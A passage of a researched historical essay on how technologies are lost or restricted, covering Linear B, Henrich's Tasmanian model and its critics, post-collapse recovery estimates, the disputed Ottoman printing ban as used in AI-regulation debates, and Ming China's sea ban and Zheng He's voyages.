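Greece lost writing altogether after about 1200 BC. Until then, scribes in palaces such as Pylos and Knossos wrote an early form of Greek in a script now called Linear B. It had nearly 90 signs for syllables, plus others for goods such as wheat and chariots. All the surviving texts are administrative, mostly lists of taxes, rations, livestock and equipment.

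Around 1200 BC most of the Greek palaces burned, for reasons historians still dispute, and nobody rebuilt the administration. Writing disappeared from the Greek record for about four centuries, until Greeks in the eighth century BC adapted the alphabet of the Phoenicians, a trading people from the coast of modern Lebanon.

Greece still had plenty of people who could have learned to write after 1200 BC. But only a few dozen scribes seem to have worked at a palace like Pylos at any one time, and the palace was their only employer. Once there were no taxes to list, young people had no reason to learn the 90 signs of Linear B. On Cyprus, where people had wider uses for a related script, syllabic writing survived for another thousand years. Other techniques still advanced in Greece after Linear B was lost. Greeks learned to work iron in the same "dark age" and eventually adopted an alphabet that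 was much easier to learn.

A rich modern state can lose a technique in much the same way. The United States made a classified material code-named Fogbank for its nuclear warheads until 1989. About a decade later, it needed more. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies, reported in 2009 that officials had kept few records of the process and that almost all the experienced staff had left. Relearning the process took years and cost tens of millions of dollars.

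### What the Tasmanians stopped making

In Greece, the people who used a technique lost their employer. People in Tasmania may have lost useful skills without any war, plague or collapse of government, which is why researchers have theorized so much about it.

People walked to Tasmania about 34,000 years ago, before the sea cut it off from mainland Australia some 12,000 to 10,000 years ago with a strait 200 kilometres wide. In *Demography and Cultural Evolution* (2004), the anthropologist Joseph Henrich put the Tasmanian toolkit at the time of European contact at about 24 items. Aboriginal Australians on the mainland had nearly all of these and hundreds more, including boomerangs, spear-throwers, fishing nets and sewn bark canoes. Henrich argued that isolation explained the difference.

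The Tasmanians' small set of tools in the eighteenth century doesn't prove that they lost any, because they may never have had more. Henrich himself wrote that they had "likely lost, or never developed" the missing tools. The best archaeological evidence for loss is for bone tools, which Tasmanians made at least 18,000 years ago. At Rocky Cape, there were three stone tools for every bone tool 7,000 years ago and fifteen for every bone tool 4,000 years ago. The bone tools disappeared about 3,500 years ago.

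Tasmanians may have lost warm clothing along with bone tools. Wear on older bone tools suggests that people used some of them to work animal skins, but the Tasmanians Europeans met wore a wallaby skin over the shoulders and rubbed grease and ochre into their bare skin. The inference is reasonable, but nobody has found the earlier clothes.

The evidence that Tasmanians stopped fishing is more dramatic but more doubtful. Fish bones are common at sites from 8,000 to 5,000 years ago, when fish may have supplied about a fifth of the meat people ate. The bones disappear by 3,800 years ago. Early European accounts describe Tasmanians who were astonished to see sailors catch fish and disgusted when offered some. However, the archaeologist Everett Bassett suggested that the old bones came from the stomachs of seals that people had butchered. Henrich replied that the later layers still contain seal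 bones but no fish bones. He added that his theory didn't depend on the loss of fishing, since it would be just as puzzling if people on an island like Tasmania had never learned to fish.

Tasmanian stone tools got somewhat smaller and finer over the same millennia in which other skills were lost, and people brought the stone from farther away. A theory of the losses therefore has to explain why some skills decayed while others improved.

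### Henrich's model

Suppose that N people want to learn a skill such as making a net, and that all of them try to copy the best net-maker. Copying is hard, so a typical learner ends up worse than the best net-maker by some amount c. But learners also differ from one another, with a spread b, and now and then somebody gets lucky or tries something new and does better than the person they copied. Henrich showed that in each generation

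change in average skill = −c + b(ε + ln N)

where ε is a constant of about 0.577 and ln is the natural logarithm. (His own letters for c and b are α and β. His α has nothing to do with land's share of income.)

To derive the formula, Henrich assumed that skill follows a Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve that statisticians use for extreme values. If the peak of the curve is at m, the average is m + bε. The best of N people will on average be at m + b(ε + ln N), which is b ln N higher. The next generation copies that person and on average falls short by c − bε. Subtracting this shortfall from b ln N gives the formula.

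More learners help because the best of a large group is usually better than the best of a small one, but doubling the group adds only 0.69b, whether it grows from 100 to 200 or from one million to two million. Less obviously, variety among learners also helps. If everyone makes the same mistake, no one does better than the others, and the next generation has no improvement to copy.

A skill holds steady when the two parts of the formula cancel, which happens when

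N = e^(c/b − ε)

The ratio c/b measures how hard a skill is to pass on. The minimum number of learners needed to sustain the skill rises very quickly with this ratio.

| Copying loss divided by spread (c/b) | Smallest number of learners |
|---|---|
| 5 | 83 |
| 7 | 616 |
| 8 | 1,674 |
| 9 | 4,550 |

If 4,000 people are learning a skill with a ratio of 8, their average skill rises by 0.87b each generation. If the sea separates 1,000 of them from the rest, the average skill of those 1,000 falls by 0.52b each generation. A skill with a ratio of 5 improves at either population size, but more slowly in the smaller group. In the model, stone tools can therefore improve while harder crafts decay. The decay stops once people settle for tools that are easier to copy.

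For Tasmania, Henrich started from an estimate of 4,000 inhabitants at European contact. He left out children and assumed men and women learned different crafts, which gave him about 1,000 learners for each craft, or 800 without the oldest adults. By the formula, a group that size can keep skills with a ratio up to about 7.3 to 7.5. But Henrich had no measurements of c or b for any real tool, and he hoped archaeologists would estimate them by experiment. Without those estimates, the model can explain why some hard skill was lost but can't predict which one.

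In the model, skill can fall by default for generation after generation, even though everyone tries to learn from the best and nobody forbids anything. Inventive individuals don't necessarily stop the decline. Someone may rediscover a better net, but if too few people learn from her, copying losses will gradually erase the improvement.

Henrich considered whether Tasmanians had simply chosen the tools that suited a cold island. He compared them with the Ona and Yahgan of Tierra del Fuego, at the tip of South America, who hunted seals and birds in an even colder maritime climate. The Ona and Yahgan fished with nets and baited lines, made bone-tipped arrows in a 14-step process and sewed skins into capes and moccasins. Their population was at least twice that of Tasmania, and they had contact with larger groups to the north. The comparison makes climate an unlikely explanation for the whole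 Tasmanian pattern, though it can't rule out good local reasons for giving up a particular tool.

### Objections to the Tasmanian case

The anthropologist Dwight Read objected early on that the Tasmanians' technology may have been adequate for their needs. His later paper, *Population Size Does Not Predict Artifact Complexity*, argues that evidence from neither Tasmania nor the Pacific islands supports the model.

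In *Population size does not explain past changes in cultural complexity* (2016), Vaesen, Collard and colleagues accept only one certain loss in Tasmania, the bone points, which people made by breaking a long bone and rubbing the end on something rough. Tasmanians who had given up bone points still wove baskets, built waterproof shelters and bark canoes, mined ochre and learned long songs and dances. Most of these skills are harder than making a bone point. If isolation had destroyed the most difficult skills, Tasmanians should have lost basket weaving before they lost bone points.

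That is a serious objection. When Henrich, Boyd and colleagues replied in *Understanding cumulative cultural evolution*, they left the Tasmanian evidence for a separate paper, saying that little in the theory depended on one case. The two sides also disagree about the canoes. Vaesen and colleagues call them seaworthy, while Henrich had called them crude rafts that women sometimes had to swim alongside and pull. The timing is a further difficulty, because bone tools survived for at least 6,000 years after the sea rose. That is well over 200 generations, so any loss of skill in each generation must have been tiny.

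Vaesen and colleagues also disputed the assumption that everyone copies the most skilled person. In many small societies, people report learning mostly from their parents. In simulations where children copied only a parent, or where everyone copied the most common method, larger groups did not become more skilled. Henrich and colleagues replied that the 2004 paper had already dealt with this. If learners copy the best person only a fraction p of the time and their parents otherwise, the formula is multiplied by p. Change is slower, but the smallest group that can maintain its skills stays the same size unless p is zero. They also cited the Aka, foragers in central Africa, who say that they learn most skills from their parents but whose young men learn elephant hunting from great hunters. Henrich's side has the stronger argument, since learners need to look beyond the family only some of the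 time.

Another objection is that a population can become less skilled at making a tool without abandoning it. If net-makers get worse and catch 90 fish a day instead of 100, they can keep using nets, practise more or eat something else. Henrich and colleagues replied that many tools fail all at once. A bow, for example, is useless if people forget how to make the string. Each description is true of some tools, but the reply doesn't fit a bone point, which has no part like a bowstring.

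### Tests on islands and in the laboratory

If the model is right, larger groups should have more tools and more complicated ones. Michelle Kline and Robert Boyd tested this in 2010 with fishing equipment from ten Pacific island societies at about the time of early European contact. Islands suit the test because the sea limits how much people learn from their neighbours. Kline and Boyd counted the kinds of tool and the working parts in each. Ridley, a journalist who described the study, writes that a stick for prying clams off a reef counted as one part and a baited crab trap as 16.

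*Population size predicts technological complexity in Oceania* reports that islands with smaller populations had fewer and simpler tools. Malekula, with 1,100 people, had 13 kinds of fishing tool, while Hawaii, with 275,000, had 71. That is about five and a half times as many kinds of tool for 250 times as many people. The relationship between population and tool count was also loose. The Trobriand Islands, with 8,000 people, had only 19 kinds of tool, fewer than Tikopia had with 1,500. The study covered only ten societies, which is a very small sample.

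Later tests gave mixed results. *Population Size and Cultural Evolution in Nonindustrial Food-Producing Societies* covers 40 groups of small-scale farmers and herders. Differences in population accounted for 27 percent of the variation in how many tools they used to get food and 39 percent of the variation in how many parts those tools had. The risk of food shortages explained no further variation. But Vaesen and colleagues counted eight studies that had tested population against at least one rival explanation, and only this one and Kline and Boyd's found the predicted link between population and tool complexity. In most of the others, several of which covered hunter-gatherers, the risk of food shortages predicted complexity better. Vaesen and colleagues add that larger societies have more specialists, who get more practice, and that neither of the two favourable studies controlled for this.

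Henrich and colleagues replied that a census is the wrong measure on a continent, where a band of 300 people may learn from thousands of neighbours. That is fair, but it makes the theory hard to refute, because researchers can blame any negative result on unrecorded contacts. The definition of complexity also matters. *Complexity and Demographic Explanations of Cumulative Culture* (Querbes, Vaesen and Houkes, 2014) found a much smaller role for population in models that define a complex tool as one whose parts depend heavily on each other. *Modelling effects of inter-group contact* notes that population may predict toolkits better among food producers than among hunter-gatherers, a group that includes the Tasmanians.

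Laboratory experiments avoid the problem of unrecorded contact. Maxime Derex and colleagues (2013) had groups of two, four, eight or sixteen people play a computer game in which they could make a simple arrowhead or a complicated fishing net. Everyone first saw a demonstration of both. The net earned more but was easier to get wrong. Players could see how well the others in their group had done and choose whom to copy. Larger groups improved their designs more often and were more likely to keep both tools in use. According to Henrich and colleagues' summary of the result, small groups were much more likely to fall back on the simple tool and permanently lose the better one.

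*Increasing population size can inhibit cumulative cultural evolution* found the opposite in another experiment. Successive generations of participants made paper planes after seeing the work of one, two or four predecessors. The planes flew farther over the generations only when each participant had one predecessor to copy. Participants who saw the work of more predecessors had access to better planes but made poor use of them, perhaps because they couldn't keep so many designs in mind.

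These results support a modest version of the idea. A small, isolated group can lose a difficult skill simply because too few people learn it well, and a larger group is safer if its members can recognize the best designs and copy them. Pacific canoes may be a clearer real example than Tasmanian bone points. The anthropologist W. H. R. Rivers reported in 1912 that people in the Torres Islands, in what is now northern Vanuatu, had only flimsy bamboo rafts that were useless for fishing. Their ancestors must have arrived in something better, the islanders had suitable wood, and it is hard to see why they would stop wanting good canoes. But Henrich admits that Rivers's evidence is too thin to establish why the canoes were lost.

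### Would a modern collapse bring long stagnation?

No modern country is as isolated as Tasmania, so the nearest equivalent would be a catastrophe that destroyed industry everywhere. Luisa Rodriguez's *What is the likelihood that civilizational collapse would cause technological stagnation?* (2022) tried to estimate how long recovery would take. She wrote it in 2019 and 2020 and later posted it on the Effective Altruism Forum as an unfinished draft, warning that parts of it were probably wrong. It is still useful because she gives her assumptions in numbers.

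She considers a bad case, in which the survivors' descendants have lost both industry and farming and live by hunting and gathering. She is less worried about farming, because people in several regions took it up independently once the climate settled after the last ice age, and she expects this would happen again. Industrialisation is harder to judge because it began only once, in Britain, and then spread before anyone else could have industrialised independently. Some historians think Rome or Song China came close to industrialising, while others think Britain had a rare combination of coal, high wages, institutions and scientific culture.

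Rodriguez treats industrialisation as a random event with the same chance of happening every year. Her central guess is that a farming society would take about 10,000 years to industrialise, with a 90 percent range from 500 to 30,000. Her pessimistic guess is 90,000 years, which would mean Britain was very lucky to industrialise when it did, but one event isn't enough evidence to choose between the two guesses.

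She then shortens these times because survivors would have scrap metal, seed vaults, books, and engines and generators to take apart. With fairly simple tools, crop rotation and home-made fertiliser, one farm worker could feed five other people, freeing them for other work. But easily reached coal and other resources would be scarcer than in 1750. On balance, she expects recovery to go 3 to 90 times as fast as the first industrialisation, which gives 100 to 3,700 years in the better case and 1,000 to 33,000 in the worse one.

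The older cases give some reason to doubt the fast end of that range. Western builders stopped making Roman concrete even though Vitruvius's book survived. The Greeks regained writing by adapting a neighbour's script, but after a worldwide collapse there might be no neighbour in better shape. But far more people can read now than in AD 500, and a library holds instructions for thousands of crafts. In Henrich's terms, a good manual lowers the copying loss, so a smaller group can keep a skill alive.

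Rodriguez puts the chance that humanity would eventually recover at between 97 and 99.99 percent. She gets this range by comparing her recovery times with the risk of extinction from natural causes, which she sets at 1 in 870,000 a year. The result sounds more certain than it is, because it includes only the risk that an asteroid, a supervolcano or something similar would kill everyone before recovery was complete. She assumes that people who survived long enough would industrialise again. By the time she posted the draft, Rodriguez thought long stagnation somewhat more likely than she had when writing it, mainly because extreme global warming could make farming much harder than it was for the first farmers. Temperatures might not return to present levels for hundreds of thousands of years.

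## Did the Ottoman Empire ban printing, and did it fall behind because of that?

The Ottoman Empire is the favourite example of a state that supposedly kept a technique out by decree, whereas nobody in Greece or Tasmania ordered people to give one up. In the version that Omar Al Olama told in November 2023, three groups persuaded the sultan to ban the press. Calligraphers feared for their jobs, religious scholars warned that people would print fake copies of the Quran, and the sultan's advisers didn't know what the technology would do and wanted to see what happened to other societies first. Hetzner dates the ban to 1515, under Selim I. Al Olama did support some government action on AI, such as retraining workers and letting those too old for retraining retire early.

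Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, drew the same comparison on the Lex Fridman Podcast in March 2024, in *Why the Ottoman empire banned the printing press*. He said that the ban lasted 200 years but covered only Arabic, so people could still print in Latin or Hebrew. He had assumed that the rulers wanted to protect religious dogma and their own control, until Al Olama told him about the calligraphers. LeCun asked whose jobs a ban on AI would protect. He granted that printing had also brought Europe two centuries of religious conflict, but doubted that anyone today would call its overall effect negative.

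LeCun returned to the subject in June 2026 at VivaTech, a technology fair in Paris, while the United States was blocking foreigners from using Anthropic's Fable and Mythos 5 models. According to TechCentral.ie's *LeCun blasts Fable and Mythos bans* (2026), he likened the block to banning the printing press and called it a medieval way to keep people stupid. French Tech Journal's *LLM-pilled* describes a talk at the same fair in which he named the Catholic Church and the Ottoman Empire as having resisted the press, and accused companies like Anthropic of lobbying to outlaw open-source AI. LeCun has a stake in this, because his new company, AMI Labs, is built on open source. The comparison also fits poorly, because the Ottomans supposedly kept a foreign invention from their own subjects, while the American government was keeping a domestic one from foreigners.

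### Was there a ban?

The story of the decrees goes back to a French book of 1584. In a chapter on Gutenberg, the priest and geographer André Thevet wrote that Bayezid II had forbidden the Turks to use printed books in 1483, on pain of death, and that his son Selim I had confirmed the order in 1515. Later writers usually moved the first date to 1485 and changed the ban to one on printing in Arabic script. Schwartz (2017), in *Did Ottoman Sultans Ban Print?*, traced the citations back to Thevet and treats the story as a rumour that began in Europe.

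Thevet gave no source, and in the same passage he wrote that Armenians copied all their books by hand, although they had opened a press in Istanbul in 1567. Blair (2023), a book historian who taught Schwartz, calls Thevet unreliable and notes that he knew no Arabic. In the late eighteenth century, an official at the French royal library cited manuscript notes as evidence for the order of 1515, but nobody has identified the manuscript, and Schwartz suspected that this claim also came from Thevet.

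Leber's *Dealing with Printing in Sixteenth-Century Constantinople* adds two reasons for doubt. In 1483, the year of the supposed first ban, Bayezid received a printed Italian geography as a gift from Florence. Ten years later, Jewish exiles from Spain set up a press in his capital without any special permission. The gift is weak evidence, since Bayezid could have owned a printed book while banning printing for his subjects. The Jewish press is better evidence against a general ban, but it doesn't rule out one limited to Arabic script.

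Schwartz found evidence for only two of the four decrees that writers had described as bans, and neither banned anything. In 1588, Murad III ordered officials to protect two Italian merchants who were importing printed books in Arabic, Persian and Turkish, because people had been seizing their goods and paying little or nothing. In 1727, Ahmed III licensed a press in Istanbul.

But the failure to find the decrees is weaker evidence against a ban than it seems. In 1911 the writer Mystakidis mentioned the edict as if it existed, and five years later a critic replied that the Ottoman archives held no edicts from before 1553. If the critic was right, Mystakidis can't have seen the edict there, but historians shouldn't expect to find it there even if it was issued.

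Coşgel, Miceli and Rubin recount this exchange in *The Political Economy of Mass Printing* (2010 working paper, published as a journal article in 2012). They accept that nobody has shown the decree existed, but still think there was some severe restriction. The 1727 licence promises that printing will be "unveiled like a bride" and never hidden again, and before 1700 all printed books in Arabic script came from abroad. The sixteenth-century traveller Nicolas de Nicolay also wrote that exiles from Spain and Portugal printed in several languages but were not allowed to print Turkish or Arabic. Pearse (2009) quotes him in *Printing banned by Islam?* and concludes that there was a ban in practice, whatever its legal form.

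Luigi Ferdinando Marsigli, an Italian count who lived among Ottoman soldiers as a prisoner of war in the late seventeenth century, denied that any law prohibited printing. His testimony is good evidence against a formal ban, since he knew the language and later ran a press. But he also wrote that when Christians and Jews wanted to introduce printing, the Turks said they didn't want to stop the copyists from earning a living, which sounds like a refusal.

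There was most likely no general ban, but non-Muslims couldn't print in Arabic script and a Muslim printer would have expected to need approval. Leber thinks the authorities never prohibited printing at all. She may be right, because a licence doesn't prove an earlier ban. European printers often sought royal privileges for books that were already legal.

### The presses people did open

LeCun's qualification about Arabic is important and nearly right, but the distinction was between scripts rather than languages. In 1610, a monastery on Mount Lebanon printed a prayer book in Arabic using Syriac letters. The dates below come mostly from Ayalon's *The Arabic Print Revolution*.

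| First known press | Place | Script | Printers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1493 | Istanbul | Hebrew | Jewish exiles from Spain |
| 1567 | Istanbul | Armenian | Armenians |
| 1610 | Mount Lebanon | Syriac | Christian monastery |
| 1627 | Istanbul | Greek | Greeks |
| 1706 | Aleppo | Arabic | Arab Christians |
| 1727 | Istanbul | Arabic | Ibrahim Müteferrika, a convert to Islam |

The Aleppo press produced eight religious works and closed after five years. Müteferrika's lasted longer. He came from Transylvania, converted to Islam and made a career at the Ottoman court. In a treatise for the sultan, he described the benefits of printing and asked to print dictionaries and books on subjects such as history, medicine and astronomy. His own request left out Islamic law, commentary on the Quran, the traditions of the Prophet and theology. The empire's highest religious authority, the şeyhülislam, ruled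 that such a press would benefit the community if educated people checked the proofs, and the sultan appointed three judges and the head of a Sufi lodge to check them.

Religious scholars thus helped run the press from the start. Başaran (2023), in *Reconsidering the Role of Ulema and Scribal Actors in the Ottoman Transition*, finds that they were also the main people who revived it after Müteferrika's death. Some religious scholars objected to printing, according to research Ayalon cites, but the group was clearly divided. A revolt in 1730 overthrew the sultan who had granted the licence, but Müteferrika kept printing under the next one.

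He had few imitators, though. By the time he died in the 1740s, he had printed 16 books, about 10,000 copies in all. Ayalon counts 24 titles and about 13,000 copies for Istanbul in the whole period from 1727 to 1800, or fewer than 180 copies a year. (Coşgel and colleagues count 33 books, which is still a small number.) European printers had produced some 30,000 titles and at least 15 million copies by 1500, about 50 years after Gutenberg started.

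Printing in Arabic script became common only in the nineteenth century. According to Schwartz's *Meaningful Mediums*, Cairo had government printing from the 1820s and commercial presses from the 1850s. In Istanbul, six new presses published 278 books in the decade after 1831. So even if there was a ban, printing took about a century after it ended to become common.

### Why did printing in Arabic script spread so late?

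Coşgel and colleagues point out that the Ottomans took up guns within a few decades of encountering them, so a general dislike of foreign inventions can't explain their attitude to the press. They argue that rulers cared about how each technology affected their tax revenue.

Suppose that a new technology can raise the surplus a society produces from 1 to some higher level θ, depending on how freely people may use it. The ruler collects part of that surplus, but how much he can collect depends on whether his subjects think he has a right to it. In the model, his revenue is proportional to

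θ · e^(γθ)

where γ is the effect of the technology on his legitimacy. If γ is positive, the technology makes people readier to pay and he gains twice. If γ is negative, he gets a smaller share of a larger surplus, and his revenue rises with θ only as long as 1 + γθ is above zero.

For example, if free use of the press would double the surplus, the ruler's best choice depends on how much the press would damage his legitimacy.

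| γ | Change in revenue if he allows everything | His best choice |
|---|---|---|
| −0.25 | +56% | Allow everything |
| −0.8 | −10% | Allow limited use, up to θ = 1.25 |
| −1.2 | −40% | Ban it |

A self-interested ruler may therefore ban something that would make his country richer. Coşgel and colleagues argue that the Ottoman sultans were in this position because they relied on religious scholars to tell people to obey them and pay their taxes. Ebussuud, the most famous şeyhülislam of the sixteenth century, even ruled that the tithe, nominally a tenth, could be as high as half. The scholars' influence depended on teaching in person. A student had to read a text aloud to his teacher and show that he understood it before he could teach it. Cheap books would have weakened that influence by letting people learn without a teacher.

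Guns, by contrast, won new territory to tax and made soldiers more effective tax collectors. In Europe, rulers had been relying less on the Church since the late thirteenth century, and universities had created a market for books outside its control. Ottoman scholars lost much of their standing in the seventeenth century, as a few families took over the top posts and corruption spread, so by 1727 the sultan had less to lose by allowing printing.

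This is the best worked-out explanation, and it accounts for both the guns and the press. But nobody has measured γ or can measure it, so the model could fit almost any outcome. This reason for restricting printing appears in no known Ottoman document, and Ayalon notes that local sources contain almost nothing on the subject before the eighteenth century.

The evidence that calligraphers held back printing is thinner than Al Olama's account suggests. Marsigli claimed that Istanbul had 90,000 copyists, though later historians usually give his figure as 80,000. Ayalon points out that the city had perhaps 200,000 to 250,000 adult men, so even the lower figure would make about one man in three a copyist or bookmaker. Mokyr has argued that workers often organise against inventions that threaten them, but historians don't know whether Istanbul's copyists had a guild that could have done so. The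 scribes of Paris had a guild, but they delayed printing there by only about 20 years. Başaran finds that when printing finally grew in Istanbul, calligraphers took jobs in it and helped design the books.

Arabic script made printing more expensive. Its letters join together and change shape with their position in a word, so a printer needs many more pieces of type than for the Latin alphabet. But European printers had solved this problem by the early sixteenth century and sold Arabic books in the empire. In the nineteenth century, lithography made printing the script easier still because it can reproduce handwriting. The difficulty of the script could explain expensive books or a late start, but it could hardly explain a delay of more than two centuries.

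Leber thinks printing was slow to take off in the Ottoman Empire mainly because demand was low. Historians generally put Ottoman literacy at 2 or 3 percent as late as 1800, although nobody has studied it systematically, and imports could have supplied the few people who wanted printed books. Ayalon objects that most Europeans were also poor and illiterate when printing took off there. He points instead to how Muslims used texts. Teachers and students gave special weight to hearing a text read aloud, and manuscripts met their other needs well enough.

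Müteferrika's modest output is weaker evidence for the demand explanation than it seems. He had permission and a working press and still produced little, but his licence excluded most of the religious books that Muslims might have bought. Leber herself notes that the empire's Jews and Christians mainly wanted religious books, so his sales were not a fair test of what a free press could have sold. In the 1530s, a Venetian printer produced an Arabic Quran, probably hoping to sell it to Ottoman Muslims. It seems to have failed, but it was full of errors, which may explain why.

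There was some demand for printing. The seventeenth-century scholar Katip Çelebi complained that he could include only a few maps in his geography because printing was not in common use in his country. The most likely explanation for printing's limited use is a mixture of weak demand and official restrictions that kept printers out of the most promising part of the market, though how much each mattered is unknown.

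Schwartz calls it ahistorical to ask why the Ottomans were late to printing, because the question takes Europe's experience as the standard (abstract quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Did Ottoman Sultans ban print?*, 2023). Ayalon thinks comparing the Ottomans with Europe is legitimate if historians watch their own assumptions. Schwartz has a point about the word "late", which implies that the Ottomans were on their way to printing and something delayed them. There is little sign that many Ottomans saw it that way before the eighteenth century.

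### Did the delay make the empire fall behind?

The best evidence that printing raised growth is still Jeremiah Dittmar's 2011 comparison of European cities, in which cities with a press by 1500 grew about 60 percent faster over the next century. Printers might have chosen cities that were already about to grow, so Dittmar also used distance from Gutenberg's Mainz to estimate the effect. Printing spread outward from Mainz, and nearby cities tended to get presses earlier for reasons that had little to do with their prospects. The estimated effect remained under this method.

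Joerg Baten and Jan Luiten van Zanden compared whole countries and found that the number of books produced per person, their measure of advanced literacy, was related to later economic growth. This is weaker evidence, because a country that is getting richer also buys more books. Coşgel and colleagues cite both studies, along with work suggesting that printed business news helped connect European markets.

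None of this gives a figure for the Ottoman Empire. Dittmar's result compares cities within Europe, and some of the growth may have come from people and trade moving to the printing cities from elsewhere. A press would probably also have had a smaller effect in a region with few readers, at least at first. Nobody seems to have made a comparable estimate for Ottoman cities, which would be hard because printing varied so little among them before 1800. The Jewish presses of Istanbul and Salonika offer a rough check, but the evidence covers only one industry. Salonika's Jewish cloth industry declined in the seventeenth century despite the presses.

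The direction of causation is also unclear. Low literacy reduced demand for books, and a shortage of cheap books kept literacy low. Coşgel and colleagues note that Europe's earlier start in printing may partly explain the gap in literacy. They also cite estimates that real wages in Istanbul were already well below those in north-western Europe at the start of the sixteenth century. Printing was then only about 50 years old, so it can't have caused much of the wage gap. Lower wages probably explain some of the lack of printing.

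Having the press did not guarantee growth either. Venice was Europe's leading printing centre around 1500, yet by most estimates incomes in northern Italy were no higher three centuries later.

The dates in the popular story don't fit well either. Hetzner's article links the decision of 1515 to the loss of a scientific lead that had produced algebra, but that algebra dates from ninth-century Baghdad, more than four centuries before the Ottoman state existed. The Ottomans conquered Egypt in 1517 and besieged Vienna in 1529, so their power was still growing after the supposed ban. They also hadn't rejected mathematics. Murad's decree of 1588 survives because a press in Rome printed it at the back of an Arabic edition of Euclid's geometry. Many historians now doubt that the empire went into a long general decline after the sixteenth century.

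Al Olama used the Ottoman case as a warning about overregulation, but European states regulated printing too. England gave a London guild, the Stationers' Company, a monopoly over the trade, and Catholic authorities banned long lists of books. McGill University's *What the history of the printing press can teach us about AI* (2025) describes a study of the English rules by Ali Ekber Cinar, whose conclusion is nearly the opposite of Al Olama's. He thinks AI regulators should involve many groups so that powerful companies can't shape the rules to suit themselves. England's productivity grew after 1600 under a heavily regulated press, so regulation alone can't explain why the Ottomans fared differently.

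### What is left of the popular version

Al Olama is right that Muslims in the Ottoman Empire went without presses of their own for more than two centuries while printing spread across Europe. Marsigli's account gives some support to the claim that concern for copyists' jobs played a part, and the 1727 licence shows that officials restricted what people could print. There is no good evidence for the decree of 1515, or for the story that advisers decided to wait and see how other societies fared. The delay may well have reduced literacy and growth in the empire, but nobody can say by how much, and it probably wasn't the main reason western Europe became richer.

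If there was no ban, the Ottoman case also can't show how well bans work or how much harm they do. It is better evidence against the idea that useful technology spreads by default. Ottoman officials and scholars knew about printing, could buy printed books and had working presses in their capital from 1493, yet most of them did without printing in their own script until the nineteenth century.

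## Did the rulers of China and Japan halt technology by decree?

Ming China is a better test than the Ottoman Empire of whether a ruler can halt technology by decree, because nobody doubts that the main decrees existed. Human Progress also used it as the example in its essay against an AI pause. According to the essay, China led the world under the Song dynasty (960–1279) and was "destined" to stay ahead. The Mongols then conquered it, and the Ming emperors who replaced them in 1368 wanted stability above all. They banned private seafaring, burned the admiral Zheng He's fleet, dictated what people could wear and revived examinations that rewarded memorising Confucian texts. China then stagnated while Europe overtook it.

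The newsletter that promoted this argument, Human Progress' *What Went Wrong in Medieval China* (2023), also calls poverty "the default state of humanity", which is hard to reconcile with the idea that China was destined to lead. It also quotes a writer who thought that a forecaster in the early fifteenth century would have bet on China. By then the Ming dynasty had ruled for more than thirty years, and its sea ban was nearly as old.

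### The sea ban

In December 1371 the first Ming emperor, Zhu Yuanzhang, ordered that "not a single plank is allowed out to sea", as translated in *Isolation, Neglect and Decay* (2019). According to Zurndorfer's *Oceans of History, Seas of Change* (2016), the prohibitions forbade Chinese people to travel abroad without permission, build ocean-going junks, trade with foreigners or work with smugglers. Offenders could be executed and their families banished. These rules restricted trade and travel, except for the ban on building junks, which restricted a technique.

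Foreign trade continued under the ban, partly with the government's help. Foreign rulers could send missions with tribute to three Chinese ports, and merchants from places as distant as Java and Calicut could trade under licence. From 1385 to 1435, the Ming gave ships and trained sailors to the Ryukyu Islands, now part of Japan, so that the islanders could bring tribute every year. Later the islanders paid for their own ships, but had them built in the Chinese province of Fujian and hired Chinese crews. They carried Chinese goods to Japan, Korea, Siam and Malacca. Other Chinese merchants traded illegally, and by the early sixteenth century smuggling had almost entirely displaced the tribute trade along the coast. Zurndorfer reports that historians of the region have largely dropped the old view that China missed its chance at sea.

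The government's strictness also varied. *The Fujianese Maritime Trade Network and the Toyotomi Regime's Piracy Cessation Ordinances* (Nakajima) dates the first relaxation, in the South China Sea region, to the mid-fifteenth century, but the Jiajing emperor closed the whole coastline in 1525. Raids by so-called Japanese pirates, many of them Chinese, became a crisis in the following decades. In 1567 the court allowed private trade again within limits. Historians usually say the court gave in to people on the coast who wanted to trade, but Lim (2014) argues that it reached the policy step by step while trying to deal with the pirates.

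The ban therefore formally lasted 196 years, about as long as the Ottoman ban in the popular story. It was harsh, but people evaded it. It probably discouraged merchants from investing in large ships, since they couldn't openly use them, but it gave farmers and ironworkers no reason to stop improving their methods.

### Zheng He's fleet

The most famous Chinese voyages took place while the sea ban was in force. Between 1405 and 1433, Zheng He led seven state expeditions across the Indian Ocean, some of which reached East Africa. *Admiral Zheng He's Voyages to the West Oceans* (2014) describes a typical fleet of over 300 vessels and 28,000 people, with "treasure ships" more than 400 feet long. Many naval historians doubt that length because a wooden hull that size would bend and leak in heavy seas. Their estimates are closer to 200 or 250 feet. Human Progress calls the fleet 300 times larger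 than Columbus's. Columbus had three ships and about 90 men in 1492, so that figure is about right for the crews but about three times too high for the ships.

Arab, Indian and Chinese merchants had used most of the routes for centuries, so these were not voyages of discovery in Columbus's sense. *China at sea*, Mirsky's review of the historian Edward Dreyer's book on Zheng He, describes the voyages as a projection of imperial power. The emperor paid for them, and private merchants had no legal right to follow.

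The voyages were easy to end because they had one patron. The Yongle emperor, who had started them, died in 1424. His grandson sent one more fleet in 1431, and Zheng He died on the way home, as The China Project's *The last voyage of famed Chinese admiral Zheng He* recounts. *The Cessation of Zheng He's Voyages and the Beginning of Private Sailings* (Siu, 2023) attributes the end of the programme after 1436 to a struggle over money between emperors and officials. Once the officials had won, the court had less need to keep private sailors off the sea. Local governments wanted the business, so they let fishing boats go to sea, and some of these traded with foreigners. If Siu is right, ending the voyages helped to loosen the ban on private sailing. The government also had other uses for its money. The rebuilt Grand Canal could carry grain north without sea transport, and in 1449 Mongols captured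 the emperor.

Historians have no good contemporary evidence that the government burned the fleet. Most of the ships probably rotted, or the navy dismantled or reused them. The story may come from confusing two other events. According to a later account, an official in the 1470s hid or destroyed the records of the voyages so that nobody could repeat them. In 1525, the court ordered coastal officials to destroy private ocean-going ships.

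Clark's claim that China lost the ability to build large ocean-going ships is plausible for the very largest, which only ever had one customer. But Chinese yards kept building smaller junks for the open sea. After 1567 these sailed every year to Manila, where their owners sold silk for American silver.

### What Song China had achieved

Ironworking is the most striking Song achievement. *The Needham Puzzle* (Lin 1995) repeats an estimate that China produced 150,000 tons of iron a year in the late eleventh century, which would make its output per person five or six times Europe's. Chinese ironworkers were also smelting with coke, a coal-based fuel that British ironmasters adopted only in the eighteenth century.

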